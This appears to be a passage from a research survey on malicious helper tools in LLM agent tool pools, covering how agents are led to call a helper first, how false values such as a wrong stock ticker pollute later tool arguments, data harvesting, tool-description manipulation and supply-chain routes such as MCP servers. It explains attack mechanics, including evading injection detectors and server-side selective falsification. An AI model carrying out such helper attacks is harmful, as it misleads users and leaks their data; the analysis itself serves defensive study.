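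But that account fits imperfectly. It builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends what to whom, about whom and on what authority. A false ticker need not misrepresent any of these, because the user authorised a search for company news. The theory applies more easily to harvesting, because sending the user's net worth to a ticker converter is an inappropriate flow even if the converter returns AAPL.

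Both definitions have awkward results. Under the broad one, a fraudulent press release that an agent reads while researching a company could count as prompt injection. Under the narrow one, rewording one sentence in a helper's description could change whether the attack counts, even if the helper still returned APLD and the user received the same advice.

It therefore seems more useful to classify the parts of the attack separately. Chang and colleagues distinguish injections that manipulate the choice of tools from those that change only the content of arguments and outputs. A helper's description, which may contain an instruction, affects the choice of tools, while the false ticker changes the content of an argument without giving any instruction. Their taxonomy classifies injected instructions, so this use of their distinction extends it to a case outside the taxonomy.

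### What depends on the label

Calling these attacks "prompt injection" doesn't change the harm, but it can mislead people who choose defences. A filter that searches tool outputs for instructions will find none in APLD. A developer who uses the broad definition and reads that the filter "stops prompt injection" might wrongly assume that it covers malicious helpers.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a related weakness with 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in only one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause falsely claimed authority for an action. Neither email contained the usual phrases telling a model to ignore its instructions. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at separating the emails with the false claim from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores don't carry over directly to malicious helper tools,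 because the emails made false claims about permission rather than supplying false data to a tool. In both cases, though, a detector can't tell from the text alone whether the claim is true.

A model that resists injected instructions may still accept false data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from web search, code execution and other LLM agents. It measured how often a corrupted result changed an answer the model had got right without the tool. No model consistently resisted corrupted results from all three sources.

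Chang and colleagues recommend that developers of defences state which types of attack they tested. They reviewed nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the range of possible attacks. For malicious helpers, it would be useful for developers to state whether their tests included a tool description without commands and a tool that returned a plausible false value.

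An investigator can avoid the dispute by tracing where a value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, treats indirect prompt injection as a question of whether malicious content influenced a later tool call or argument. In the Apple example, a trace would show that YahooFinance's argument came from Company2Ticker, but not that APLD was the wrong ticker.

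## Why an agent calls the helper first

The user in the Apple example never mentioned a ticker, and YahooFinance takes one as input, according to its description. This gave the model a reason to call Company2Ticker first. But the call also depended on the model, which could have supplied AAPL from memory instead of using a tool.

### Inputs that need preparing

A tool may need information that the user's request doesn't contain. YahooFinance needs a ticker, and LangChain's AmadeusFlightSearch needs an airport's official code, although most travellers would name a city. LangChain's Wikidata tool takes a QID, the open database's identifier for an entry. Li and colleagues found that agents look for available tools to supply such missing information, so a helper that offers to produce the required input tends to run right before the victim tool.

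A whole group of finance tools is exposed because they need a ticker. Li and colleagues tested eight of these tools with a ticker converter as the predecessor. Agents called the converter first in every round for seven of them and in 80 percent of rounds for the eighth.

An unusual input format can also lead an agent to call a helper first, even when the agent already has the information it needs. For example, LangChain's YouTube search tool takes the search words and the number of results as a comma-separated list. A model that has both values only needs to put a comma between them, yet agents running on GPT-4o almost always called a helper described as building the list. The list would have been unnecessary if the developer had declared two separate arguments.

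An agent may call a helper first if the helper claims to check a common input format. JSON, a standard text format for structured data, requires double quotation marks around names and lower-case "true" and "false". A small mistake can make a call fail, so checking the text first looks prudent. In tests by Li and colleagues, the agent called a supposed JSON checker before using LangChain's ShellTool, which takes JSON and runs commands on a computer. The model never sees the checker's code, so the agent called it whether or not it checked anything. Agents also called a supposed URL checker before tools that take the web address of an image or document.

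Sometimes an agent calls a helper because of the stage its task has reached. When a tool returns an error, the agent has to interpret it and decide what to do. The description of LangChain's database query tool, for instance, includes an instruction to rewrite a failed query and try again. If a helper is described as explaining errors, the agent may call it before retrying, and the helper can then influence the new arguments. Such a helper can target many tools, because almost any tool can fail.

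An attacker can also get a helper called first by presenting it as a check on code that is about to run. Li and colleagues built a helper described as checking database queries for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a query. Agents always called it before running the query. At the start of tasks, they also called a tool described as screening for malicious prompts. Several companies sell real tools of this kind, so it isn't strange in itself for a helper to offer such checks or for a cautious agent to use them.

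The results for individual tools show how small the need can be. Each percentage in the table comes from about five rounds.

| What the victim tool takes | Victim tool | What the helper offered | Rounds in which the agent called the helper first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier | Wikidata | To find an entry's identifier | 100% |
| JSON | A tool that sends data to a website | To check the JSON | 100% |
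| A web address | A tool that fetches a web page | To check the address | 80% |
| Code | A Python interpreter | To check the syntax | 100% |
| Ordinary search words | DuckDuckGo search | To format the query | 100% |
| A length of time | A tool that makes the agent wait | To check the duration | 80% |

The last two rows are the most surprising because the agent already had a usable input in both cases. A search engine accepts ordinary words, and a waiting time is a number. These helpers offered an improvement or a check that the victim tool didn't require.

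However, the table can't show which kind of input is most likely to make an agent call a helper. Li and colleagues list only the victim tools for which a helper succeeded at least once, and their scanner revised helpers that did poorly at first. The rates show that agents will call a helper for each of these inputs, but a difference of one round in five means little.

### Calling a tool instead of using memory

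In tests by Li and colleagues with no converter in the tool pool, GPT-4o-mini correctly turned the names of publicly traded companies into tickers and used the Yahoo news tool without trouble. When the researchers added a converter, the model tended to call it anyway.

Li and colleagues explain that a model's knowledge stops at its training, so some of what it remembers is out of date. Agents built on the common ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, tend to favor outside information over memory. Such an agent therefore naturally turns to a converter for every ticker, even those the model knows. Their conference slides list this preference for tools over memory among the root causes of the attack.

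Such a preference can be reasonable. Suppose that the model's memory of a ticker is right with probability m, that the converter is right with probability h, and that a call costs c, measured on the same scale. Calling the converter is worthwhile when

h − m > c.

For a small company, m might be 0.6 and h might be 0.98 (these numbers are invented). The call then improves the chance of a correct ticker by 38 percentage points, which would justify a short delay. For Apple, m is close to 1, so the call would add almost nothing. It would be sensible for a model to call the converter only for obscure companies, but a malicious converter could still deceive it about those companies. The model also has to estimate h from the description, which the attacker wrote.

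The agent seems to call the helper because it needs the ticker, not just out of a habit of calling tools. In a larger set of test queries for the Yahoo news tool, the hijack succeeded only about half the time, and rewording the helper's description didn't raise the rate. Li and colleagues found that many of the queries already contained a ticker. When the queries contained company names instead, the hijack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time.

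These two figures put a limit on the rate for queries with tickers. Let q be the share of queries that contained a ticker and r the success rate for those queries. If success was close to 100 percent for all the others, then

(1 − q) + qr ≈ 0.5, so r ≈ 1 − 0.5/q.

Since r, the rate at which agents called the converter when the query contained a ticker, can't be negative, at least half the queries must have contained one. If exactly half did, r was about zero, and even if nearly all did, it was at most about 50 percent. The agents therefore called the converter much less often when the user had typed the ticker. They seem to have preferred the tool to their own memory more strongly than they preferred it to information in the request.

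Exposure therefore also depends on who is asking. A professional trader who types tickers gives the agent less reason to call a converter than someone who types company names. To generate test queries, Li and colleagues used instructions based on the assumption that ordinary users wouldn't know tickers or airport codes. That is fair for many users, but it produces queries that make a call to the helper more likely.

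### Independent evidence on tool overuse

Researchers who weren't studying attacks have found the same tendency. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models math problems with and without tools. They counted a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. On GSM8K, a set of basic arithmetic word problems, the models still averaged 0.93 tool calls per simple problem, and only slightly more per hard problem.

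Tools also seemed to make the models less accurate on simple problems, by an average of 3 to 14 percentage points depending on the group of models. Some of that drop is probably a selection effect. Zeng and colleagues picked the simple problems because a model had done well on them without tools, so a second round of attempts would tend to go a little worse anyway. This selection effect doesn't apply to the number of unnecessary calls.

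To measure more precisely what a model knew, each model attempted every problem 1,024 times without tools. More knowledge didn't lead to fewer calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it almost always solved unaided. On problems that they could hardly ever solve, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call at all. So besides preferring tools, the models were poor at judging when they needed one.

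According to Zeng and colleagues, models make unnecessary tool calls because they misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and because their training rewards a correct final answer regardless of how many calls they made. Under such training, the number of tool calls rose by as much as 65 percent. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.

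*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) disputes the first cause. It tests whether models make needless calls because they lack a signal of when a tool is necessary, or because they have one and call the tool anyway. A simple linear predictor reduced unnecessary calls while preserving accuracy on hard tasks, with no extra reasoning by the model, which supports the second explanation. For an agent with a malicious converter in its pool, the dispute matters mainly for the remedy. If the model already holds a usable signal that it can produce Apple's ticker without a tool, developers could use that signal to skip the call.

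Mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for looking up tickers. The answer to an arithmetic problem never goes out of date, so a model has less reason to use a tool instead of relying on what it learned in training. Needless calls are therefore harder to justify in mathematics, but a model might call a lookup tool either more or less often than a calculator.

Models don't always call a tool just because it is available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, each with and without a related but unnecessary tool. With the tool available, the models answered 63.5 percent of the questions, down from 98.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials. The tool evidently changed that model's behaviour, but the model usually didn't make the call that a malicious helper depends on.

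The difference may lie in what the model is trying to do. It doesn't need a tool for a question it can answer directly. In the Apple example, the model has already decided to call YahooFinance and needs a ticker for the argument, so it calls a converter described as supplying tickers. This explanation fits the high rates that Li and colleagues found, but neither experiment tests it directly.

### Choosing between similar tools

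If the tool pool contains both a malicious converter and an honest one, the attacker needs the model to choose the malicious one. The wording of the two tools' descriptions can affect that choice.

Li and colleagues tested this with 18 legitimate tools for web search, speech generation and web browsing. Four models chose between each tool and a competitor with a reworded description. The models chose the competitor more than half the time in 60 of the 72 pairings of tool and model, exactly half the time in seven, and less than half the time in five.

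GPT-4o-mini never chose the competitor over two of the victim tools, You Search and Jina Search, and Qwen2.5 chose it over You Search only 3.4 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tools' original descriptions, which already had features that seem to make models more likely to choose a tool. But Mistral chose the competitor over both tools about 90 percent of the time, so a description that protects a tool with one model may not protect it with another.

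Llama 3.1 was the least affected by rewording. Its rate was exactly 50 percent for six of the 18 tools. Li and colleagues found that most of its rates near 50 percent came from position bias, a tendency to call whichever tool is listed first. If each tool was listed first in half the trials, a model that always called the first one would score exactly 50 percent regardless of their descriptions.

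Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured position bias by offering models two tools with the same function, description and arguments. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first one listed in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7 percent and never used the second.

Researchers edited one description in each pair of tools and tested both orders to cancel out position bias. With the most effective edits, both models used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original, even though its underlying function hadn't changed.

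A study of real services found a weaker role for promotional language. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, grouped 50 services into ten sets of five, so that every service in a set could answer the same requests. They ran 100 requests per set on each of seven models and rotated the order of the services. An unbiased model would use each service a fifth of the time. They measured the departure from that ideal as

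δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where K is the number of services in a set and Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to service i. With five services, δ is 0 if the model spreads its calls evenly and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. A separate measure of position bias, calculated in the same way, ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Position tended to matter more when no service was a clear favourite.

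The strongest predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the user's request. Promotional wording had little consistent influence. Some of Faghih and colleagues' successful edits were promotional, but the two experiments tested different things. Real services differ in many ways at once, which can hide the effect of a single phrase, whereas the same phrase may be the only difference between two otherwise identical tools.

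Even the best predictors left most of the variation unexplained. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on extra text about a single service, the model's use of that service rose from 0.6 percent to about 12 percent of requests. A model may therefore favour a tool because of its training, and a developer can't find that cause by reading the tool descriptions.

These results matter most when a legitimate tool offers the same service as the malicious helper. An agent with two ticker converters might call the malicious one because of its wording or its place in the list. If the malicious converter is the only one in the pool, the agent chooses between calling it and relying on the model's own memory. None of the three selection experiments tested that choice.

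### Whether stronger models are more exposed

Li and colleagues argue that models with stronger reasoning are normally more prone to the attack, because they can understand how the helper relates to the victim tool.

In a test of the LangChain helpers on three models, agents running on Llama-4-Scout called the helper before the victim tool in 25.9 percent of runs, compared with 57.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 75.2 percent for GPT-4o. The models' scores for mathematics on LMArena, a public ranking of language models, follow the same order, at 1317, 1387 and 1408.

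Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the test may have inflated GPT-4o's rate. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the helpers, then selected and revised them in tests with GPT-4o agents before trying the other two models, so the helpers they kept had already worked on GPT-4o. Writing a new set of helpers for each model would make the comparison fairer.

The gap between Llama-4-Scout and GPT-OSS-120B doesn't have this problem, since neither model was used in writing the helpers. But Llama-4-Scout failed partly because it used tools poorly. Besides calling the helper and the victim tool in the same message, it often invented tool names or wrote arguments that didn't fit the schema. These errors would also break a chain of legitimate tools, so its low rate isn't a sign that it treated the helper as suspicious.

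It helps to split the probability of a predecessor hijack into two parts:

P(helper runs first) = P(model can order dependent calls) × P(it chooses the helper, if it can).

A stronger model should be better at the first part, ordering its calls, which raises its exposure. Once a model does this reliably, only the second part can make much difference, and there is less reason to expect that part to keep rising. In the mathematical tests by Zeng and colleagues, the leading commercial and open models accessed through online services made fewer needless calls on average than smaller open models. However, strength alone doesn't determine how many needless calls a model makes, since GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.10 per simple problem while Gemini 3 averaged 0.86.

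In *MCPTox*, a larger study of tool poisoning, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 model settings with malicious instructions in the descriptions of tools added to 45 real MCP servers. The attack succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average and 72.8 percent of the time against o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They concluded, much as Li and colleagues did, that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better.

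Qwen3 models can run with reasoning turned on or off. Turning it on raised the success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version, and by 22 to 35 percentage points for the other three versions. This is better evidence of reasoning's effect than a comparison between different companies' models, because each version was compared with itself.

The evidence on size is weaker. With reasoning on, success rates for Qwen3 didn't rise steadily from the smallest version to the largest: they were 41.8, 27.1, 58.5 and 50.6 percent. Among the other models, GPT-4o-mini reached 61.8 percent without a reasoning mode, while the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 34.3 percent.

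The measure of success in *MCPTox* also doesn't suit malicious helpers, because the attacker first needs the agent to call the helper. In *MCPTox*, an attack succeeds only if the poisoned description makes the agent misuse a legitimate tool. If the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, Wang and colleagues record a failure, and such calls accounted for 18.9 percent of the failures they analysed.

Tool poisoning rarely succeeds against some newer models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios and 12 agent set-ups. The three newest Anthropic models had the lowest attack success rates, below 2 percent. The table compares some of their results with those of the earlier studies. A dash means the study didn't test the model.

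| Model | Helper called first, Li and colleagues | Tool poisoning, Wang and colleagues | Tool poisoning, Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 25.9% | – | 28.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9% | – | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 70.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.4% |

Llama-4-Scout and GPT-OSS-120B ranked in the same order in both tests that included them. But GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models are stronger than either and were much harder to attack. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in *MCPTox* and among the least vulnerable in Shaikh and Montaruli's test a year later, which shows how much a rate depends on the test. The two studies used different scenarios, and Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent's program to send the harmful call.

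Newer models weren't always safer. The attack's success rate was 21.6 percent on Mistral Large 2 and 43.7 percent on the newer Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that a model's resistance depends mainly on how much its company has invested in making its models resist attacks, not on the model's size or age. This fits the contrast between Anthropic and Mistral, but Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure the companies' investment.

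How far this resistance extends to malicious helpers is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Those descriptions contained instructions to send secrets to an attacker, which gave the model a reason to refuse. A ticker converter with an accurate description contains no such instruction, so a model could refuse every poisoned tool in the study and still call the converter.

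The WebMCP experiments by Lee, Chang and colleagues come closer to testing this. The malicious tool presented as a required step succeeded in 59 percent of runs, far above the rates for the newest Claude models under tool poisoning, although the models and set-up were different. Company2Ticker, however, is presented only as useful, not as required.

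## How the victim tool comes to receive altered arguments

After the model calls the malicious helper, the helper's false value normally reaches the victim tool only if the model copies it into the victim tool's arguments.

The test run in which Li and colleagues saw Nike's ticker replace Netflix's is an example. In the ordinary agent loop, a value like Nike's ticker, NKE, takes the following path:

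1. The model calls the helper and passes it the name "Netflix".
2. The helper returns NKE.
3. The agent's program adds NKE to the context as a tool result, in the same form as a result from any other tool.
4. The model writes NKE into the ticker argument of its call to the price tool.
5. The program runs the price tool with that argument.

Step 4 hides where NKE came from, because the output of a stranger's tool becomes part of the agent's own request. Unless the developer has added a way to track the origin of values, the price tool can't distinguish this ticker from one the user typed.

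The price tool has to accept NKE because other users will want Nike's price. The agent is also allowed to look up any company, so an access control would not block the request.

The false value then stays in the context, where the model can reuse it in later calls. *SoK*, a 2025 review of trust in agents' interactions, uses the term "recursive context pollution" for the risk created when tool results flow back into an agent's context.

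If the model instead writes a short program that calls several tools, steps 3 and 4 can happen inside that program. NKE could then pass from the helper to the price tool without the model reading it, so the model could not notice the wrong ticker before the call.

### A different company or different search words

Replacing Netflix with Nike changes the company the task is about. The other published alteration changes what an agent searches for. LangChain's YouTube tool searches for whatever words it receives, so it has no basis for rejecting a search.

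In one version of the election demonstration by Li and colleagues, a search about the 2024 US election became a search for claims that the election was fake and manipulated. The tool then returned disinformation videos instead of legitimate coverage. YouTube's search worked correctly and returned real results for the words it received.

Li and colleagues built this helper by hand. In their automated tests, a different helper ran before the YouTube tool in every round but never polluted that tool's input. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work on this tool, but not that it works reliably.

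Altered search words are harder to identify as wrong than an altered ticker. Anyone can look up Netflix's correct ticker, but a search has no single correct wording, and agents routinely rephrase what users ask for. A malicious helper can also add words to the user's search instead of replacing it, so some of the results may still be relevant.

### Why the false value is hard to notice

A person reading the agent's log would see a ticker where one is expected, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none. Li and colleagues ran their malicious tools' outputs through a prompt-injection detector, which classified most of them as safe. The few it flagged came from a helper that returned regular expressions (patterns for matching text), and it flagged them because of their special characters, not because of false content.

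Testing in advance may not expose a helper that, as in the election example, falsifies only certain queries. Suppose that a helper gives false answers to a share p of queries. If a tester tries k queries at random, the probability that every answer is correct is

P(no false answer) = (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p, the chance that a query gets a false answer, is 1 percent (an invented figure), a tester who tries 20 queries has an 82 percent chance of seeing only correct answers. The tester would need 299 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one false answer, and would also have to know the correct answer to each query.

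Even this calculation is generous to the tester, because it assumes that the test queries resemble those of real users.

Reading the helper's code may not reveal whether it is malicious. Li and colleagues point out that the logic for choosing when to falsify a value can run on the attacker's server, while the installed tool only relays the answer. A reviewer would then see code that sends a request and returns the reply, as many legitimate tools do.

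### Why the model believes the value

Trusting a tool over memory is often the right policy. With h and m again standing for the probabilities that the tool and the model's memory are right,

P(only the tool is right) − P(only memory is right) = h − m.

When the two sources disagree, the model does better by following whichever is right more often, because the cases in which both are right cancel out.

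In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had models answer questions in mathematics, science and other subjects once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1 percent of the questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2 percent of the questions, only the answer from memory on 2.7 percent, and neither on the remaining 4.2 percent. In these conflicts, GPT-4o would have been right more than twice as often if it had always sided with the tool than if it had always trusted its memory.

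Some weaker models, however, were right only from memory more often than they were right only with tools. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, was right from memory but wrong with tools on 33.4 percent of the questions, and right with tools but wrong from memory on 5.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues also found that models don't always choose the tool's answer when it conflicts with their own, and that their preference depends on the task.

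A malicious helper exploits the agent's tendency to trust tool output, which works well when the tools are legitimate. A helper may be accurate for enough companies to deserve trust on average, yet be designed to return wrong information about Netflix.

Models also accept tool results that contradict answers they would give correctly without the tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured this by rewriting web search results to support a chosen false answer. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former chancellor of Germany in place of the current one, the 14 models adopted it 68.0 percent of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted it 56.4 percent of the time.

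The study also included a smaller, 90-question test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 48.9 to 59.3 percent of the plausible false answers they received. When they had answered correctly without searching, a wrong search result displaced the correct answer in 33.3 to 40.0 percent of cases. They resisted false answers more often than the average model in the main test.

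How much more a model trusts a tool than a user can also depend on the kind of result. Six of the models received the same wrong calculations either from a code-running tool or in a message from the user. They adopted 40.2 percent of those from the tool and 1.8 percent of those from the user. For search results, the source made little difference. Looking up a ticker is more like a search than a calculation, so a helper that does this may gain little extra credibility from being a tool.

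### What a model could check from memory

A model is more likely to catch a false ticker for a famous company than a false identifier for an obscure Wikidata entry. The same study provides evidence on this difference because its questions and documents varied in how familiar they were likely to be. The table shows how often the models adopted a plausible false claim.

| Tool | What the claim was about | Adopted |
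|---|---|---|
| Web search | A fact that never changes | 59.7% |
| Web search | A fact that changes slowly | 66.1% |
| Web search | A fact that changes fast | 76.6% |
| Document summariser | A famous paper from before the models' training ended | 24.0% |
| Document summariser | A nineteenth-century novel | 40.8% |
| Document summariser | A paper from after their training ended | 55.4% |

Familiarity helps, most clearly with papers. The older papers included some of the best known in their fields, such as *Attention Is All You Need*, while the models couldn't have read the newer ones in training. But familiarity isn't enough, because all 14 models knew that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several still switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results.

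The tests by Li and colleagues don't show the same pattern. Helpers that supplied false tickers succeeded in some rounds, even though models know many tickers, but the helper that supplied Wikidata identifiers never succeeded. These tests had too few rounds to overturn the larger study's finding.

A model can sometimes reject a value without knowing the right one. In the search test, the models adopted only 12.6 percent of false answers that belonged to an unrelated question, such as the number 11 as the name of Germany's chancellor. They adopted 36.9 percent of invented names and implausible numbers. In the calculation test, they adopted 56.3 percent of moderately wrong results with the correct sign, but only 14.7 percent of those with the sign reversed. NKE would pass checks of this kind because it is a real ticker.

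Models don't reliably make even these checks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a tool returned a spatially impossible verdict. None of the eleven models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, challenged it.

### When doubt doesn't change the outcome

A model may flag a possible error in a value and still use it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* examined the final reasoning of Qwen3-235B in runs where it had adopted a wrong calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0 percent of those runs and the correct value in 64.2 percent. Across the search and calculation tests, agents that adopted a false result warned the user in 4.2 percent of their final answers, and most of those warnings came from a single model.

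Checking again helps only if the second check uses a different source or the first source has become reliable. *When Tools Silently Lie* tested this with 24 questions about public data tables, each run twice from a false first result. When the second check returned correct data, agents that started again were right in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47. When the second check also returned false data about the answer, neither approach produced any correct answers.

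For the Netflix task, a price tool that returned the company's name with the price would give the model better evidence than a second call to the same helper, because "Nike" would appear next to the price.

A more capable model may not solve the problem. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a type of model that learns from links between items, such as citations between papers. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and those built on stronger language models did so more completely, giving up better alternatives of their own. But in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, larger models generally resisted false results better, though not with every tool. The two studies used different tools and tasks, so neither shows how a stronger model would treat a ticker converter.

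*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading tool results with matched agents that received no tool feedback. When the misleading results persisted, an agent that benefited from accurate tools could do worse than one without feedback. A model that already knows Netflix's ticker is in a similar position, because the helper can only leave its answer unchanged or make it worse.

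Most of these experiments measured the agent's final answer, but argument pollution requires the model to copy the value into another call. In a closer test from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, six models had to look up a literary fact, match it to a number in a table, and use a second tool to calculate with that number. They adopted a false fact from search 62.6 percent of the time and one from a document summariser 49.1 percent of the time.

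The models solved more than 98 percent of these tasks when both tools returned correct results. When both returned false results, the models solved 19.8 percent if the first tool was search and 26.2 percent if it was the summariser. Because both tools were wrong at once, these figures don't show how much a false result from the first tool alone would lower the success rate.

### Harm when the victim tool reads or acts

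When the victim tool only reads data, the immediate result is wrong information. The YouTube user sees misleading videos, and the user who asked about Netflix gets Nike's price. Any further harm depends on what someone does with the information. The user may notice that the price is wrong, ask again, or check another source before deciding.

A victim tool that takes actions can do damage before the user sees anything. A tool that moves files could move the wrong one, and a tool that sends data to a website could overwrite a correct record with a false one. In tests by Li and colleagues, argument pollution succeeded against tools of both kinds. It never succeeded against LangChain's tools for deleting files and running commands, although the agent called the helper first in every round.

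The helper doesn't need permission to place stock orders. If the user has authorised the agent to place them, the order tool will accept a valid order for Nike, so an attacker who controls the ticker can influence which stock the agent trades.

| Victim tool | Possible effect of a false argument | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Video search | Misleading videos | Yes, by searching again, if the user notices |
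| Price lookup | Another company's price | Yes, if the user notices before relying on it |
| File mover | The wrong file in the wrong place | Usually, unless it replaced another file |
| Web request that changes data | A false record on another system | Only if that system allows a correction |
| Stock order | Shares in the wrong company | Perhaps by selling them, possibly at a loss |

The last row describes a possible consequence, not a test result, because the Netflix run involved only a price lookup. Li and colleagues also list database destruction and denial of service as possible consequences of polluting.

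An agent can read data and act on it within a single task. For example, a trading agent might look up a price, decide that it is low, and place an order without asking the user. Even if the helper polluted only the price lookup, which is read-only, the agent's next call would spend money. The risk therefore depends on both the tool that first receives the false value and everything the agent can do with the result.

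*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences belong in MCP systems, identifies the program that hosts the model as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. That program has access to both the proposed call and the state of the task. Distinguishing reading from acting matters most there, because a mistaken order is easier to stop than to reverse.

### What the helper learns

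Harvesting does harm even if the helper returns only correct values, because the helper's code can send the arguments it receives to the attacker.

Li and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for the nearest airport. Their malicious helper was presented as a way to check the location the user had given. Whenever the agent had the user's physical address from the conversation or earlier tasks, the helper received it too. The agent could still have found the right airport, so the user would have had no reason to suspect a leak.

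The data at risk depends on the victim tool. The examples Li and colleagues identified include medical search queries, people's names, file paths and commands. For the tools that delete files and run commands, pollution failed, but the helpers still harvested data in most rounds.

A helper can collect more than the victim tool needs. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious tools could get agents to hand over their context. The tools obtained users' prompts, conversation histories and lists of installed tools. The paper notes that a list of tools can itself reveal a user's interests, profession or employer. The malicious tools didn't have to run before a particular victim tool, so the results concern harvesting in general.

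Blocking a tool's access to files doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent sends the data itself. Limiting the arguments to what the helper needs would protect the home address in the airport example, but the helper still needs some data to work. If an agent used the same malicious ticker converter for every financial question, the attacker could build a record of the companies the user was following.

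## How a malicious helper gets into an agent's set of tools

A malicious helper is harmless until someone loads it into an agent's pool of tools. Li and colleagues loaded theirs by hand, so they had to argue separately that a real attacker could get one in. They base this argument on where developers get tools and how little anyone checks them.

### Routes into the pool

Outside contributors write many of the tools in shared collections such as LlamaHub. Li and colleagues call some of the guidelines for reviewing these tools immature and poorly suited to security. They cite as evidence dozens of exploitable vulnerabilities that independent auditors found in contributed tools, including one in a LlamaIndex command-line tool that let attackers run operating-system commands. These findings show that code with serious security faults reached users, but they don't show that anyone contributed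 a malicious tool, because vulnerabilities are usually mistakes. The LangChain and LlamaIndex contribution guides that the paper cites date from 2024, and either project may have tightened its rules since.

Importing a whole toolkit can bring in a helper that the developer never looked at. For example, a ticker converter would seem to belong among finance tools. The attacker has to write the toolkit or get a contribution into someone else's, so this route usually also depends on weak review.

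Some platforms don't review tools. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and related software, developers can publish a tool directly to the repository. Other platforms may only link to tools in their developers' GitHub repositories, so the platform has no copy to check.

MCP servers are the most open route. LangChain and LlamaIndex have official repositories, but Li and colleagues report that anyone can submit an MCP server without restriction. The number of tools also makes them hard to review carefully. Hu and colleagues report that mcp.so, a public listing of MCP servers, reached more than 20,000 tools in about a year. Another site, skillsmp, collected more than 934,000 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load) within several months. A reviewer who spent one minute on each skill would need about seven and a half years of full-time work.

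### Descriptions that arrive at run time

The tool description a developer reads and approves may differ from the one the agent reads. Some toolkits install one general-purpose piece of code that creates the individual tools when the agent starts, and the tools' names and descriptions can come from a remote server. Li and colleagues cite LangChain's tool for Zapier, a service that connects other applications, as an example.

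A toolkit built this way doesn't need a separately written tool for each of a service's hundreds of functions, and the service's author can add a function without asking every developer to install an update. The drawback is that the text can change after someone has reviewed it.

In the notation used earlier, suppose a reviewer approves the tool t₀ = (d₀, f₀, arg₀) and the agent later uses t₁ = (d₁, f₁, arg₁). The approval applies to t₁ only if the description and arguments are the same and the code behaves the same way. If the agent receives the description at run time, d₁ can differ from d₀ even though the developer installed exactly the package the reviewer read.

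Microsoft describes how an approved tool could become malicious in a company. A finance team connects its agent to an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The service's owner approves the server for production without a separate security review. A later update adds hidden instructions to the tool's description but doesn't change its name or user-facing summary. In set-ups that don't require fresh approval, the agent starts using the new description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its call to the server. The server returns a plausible answer, and the analyst doesn't notice anything wrong.

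Company2Ticker wouldn't need a description that changes at run time, because an accurate one is enough to get it called. Such changes matter more for helpers whose descriptions contain instructions a reviewer would reject.

### Is this an ordinary malicious dependency?

Developers already build software from dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote, and attackers already publish malicious ones. This suggests an objection to treating malicious helpers as a new problem:

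1. A tool is a dependency like any other.
2. Developers know that they should check dependencies before using them.
3. An attack that begins with an unchecked tool therefore begins with a familiar mistake.
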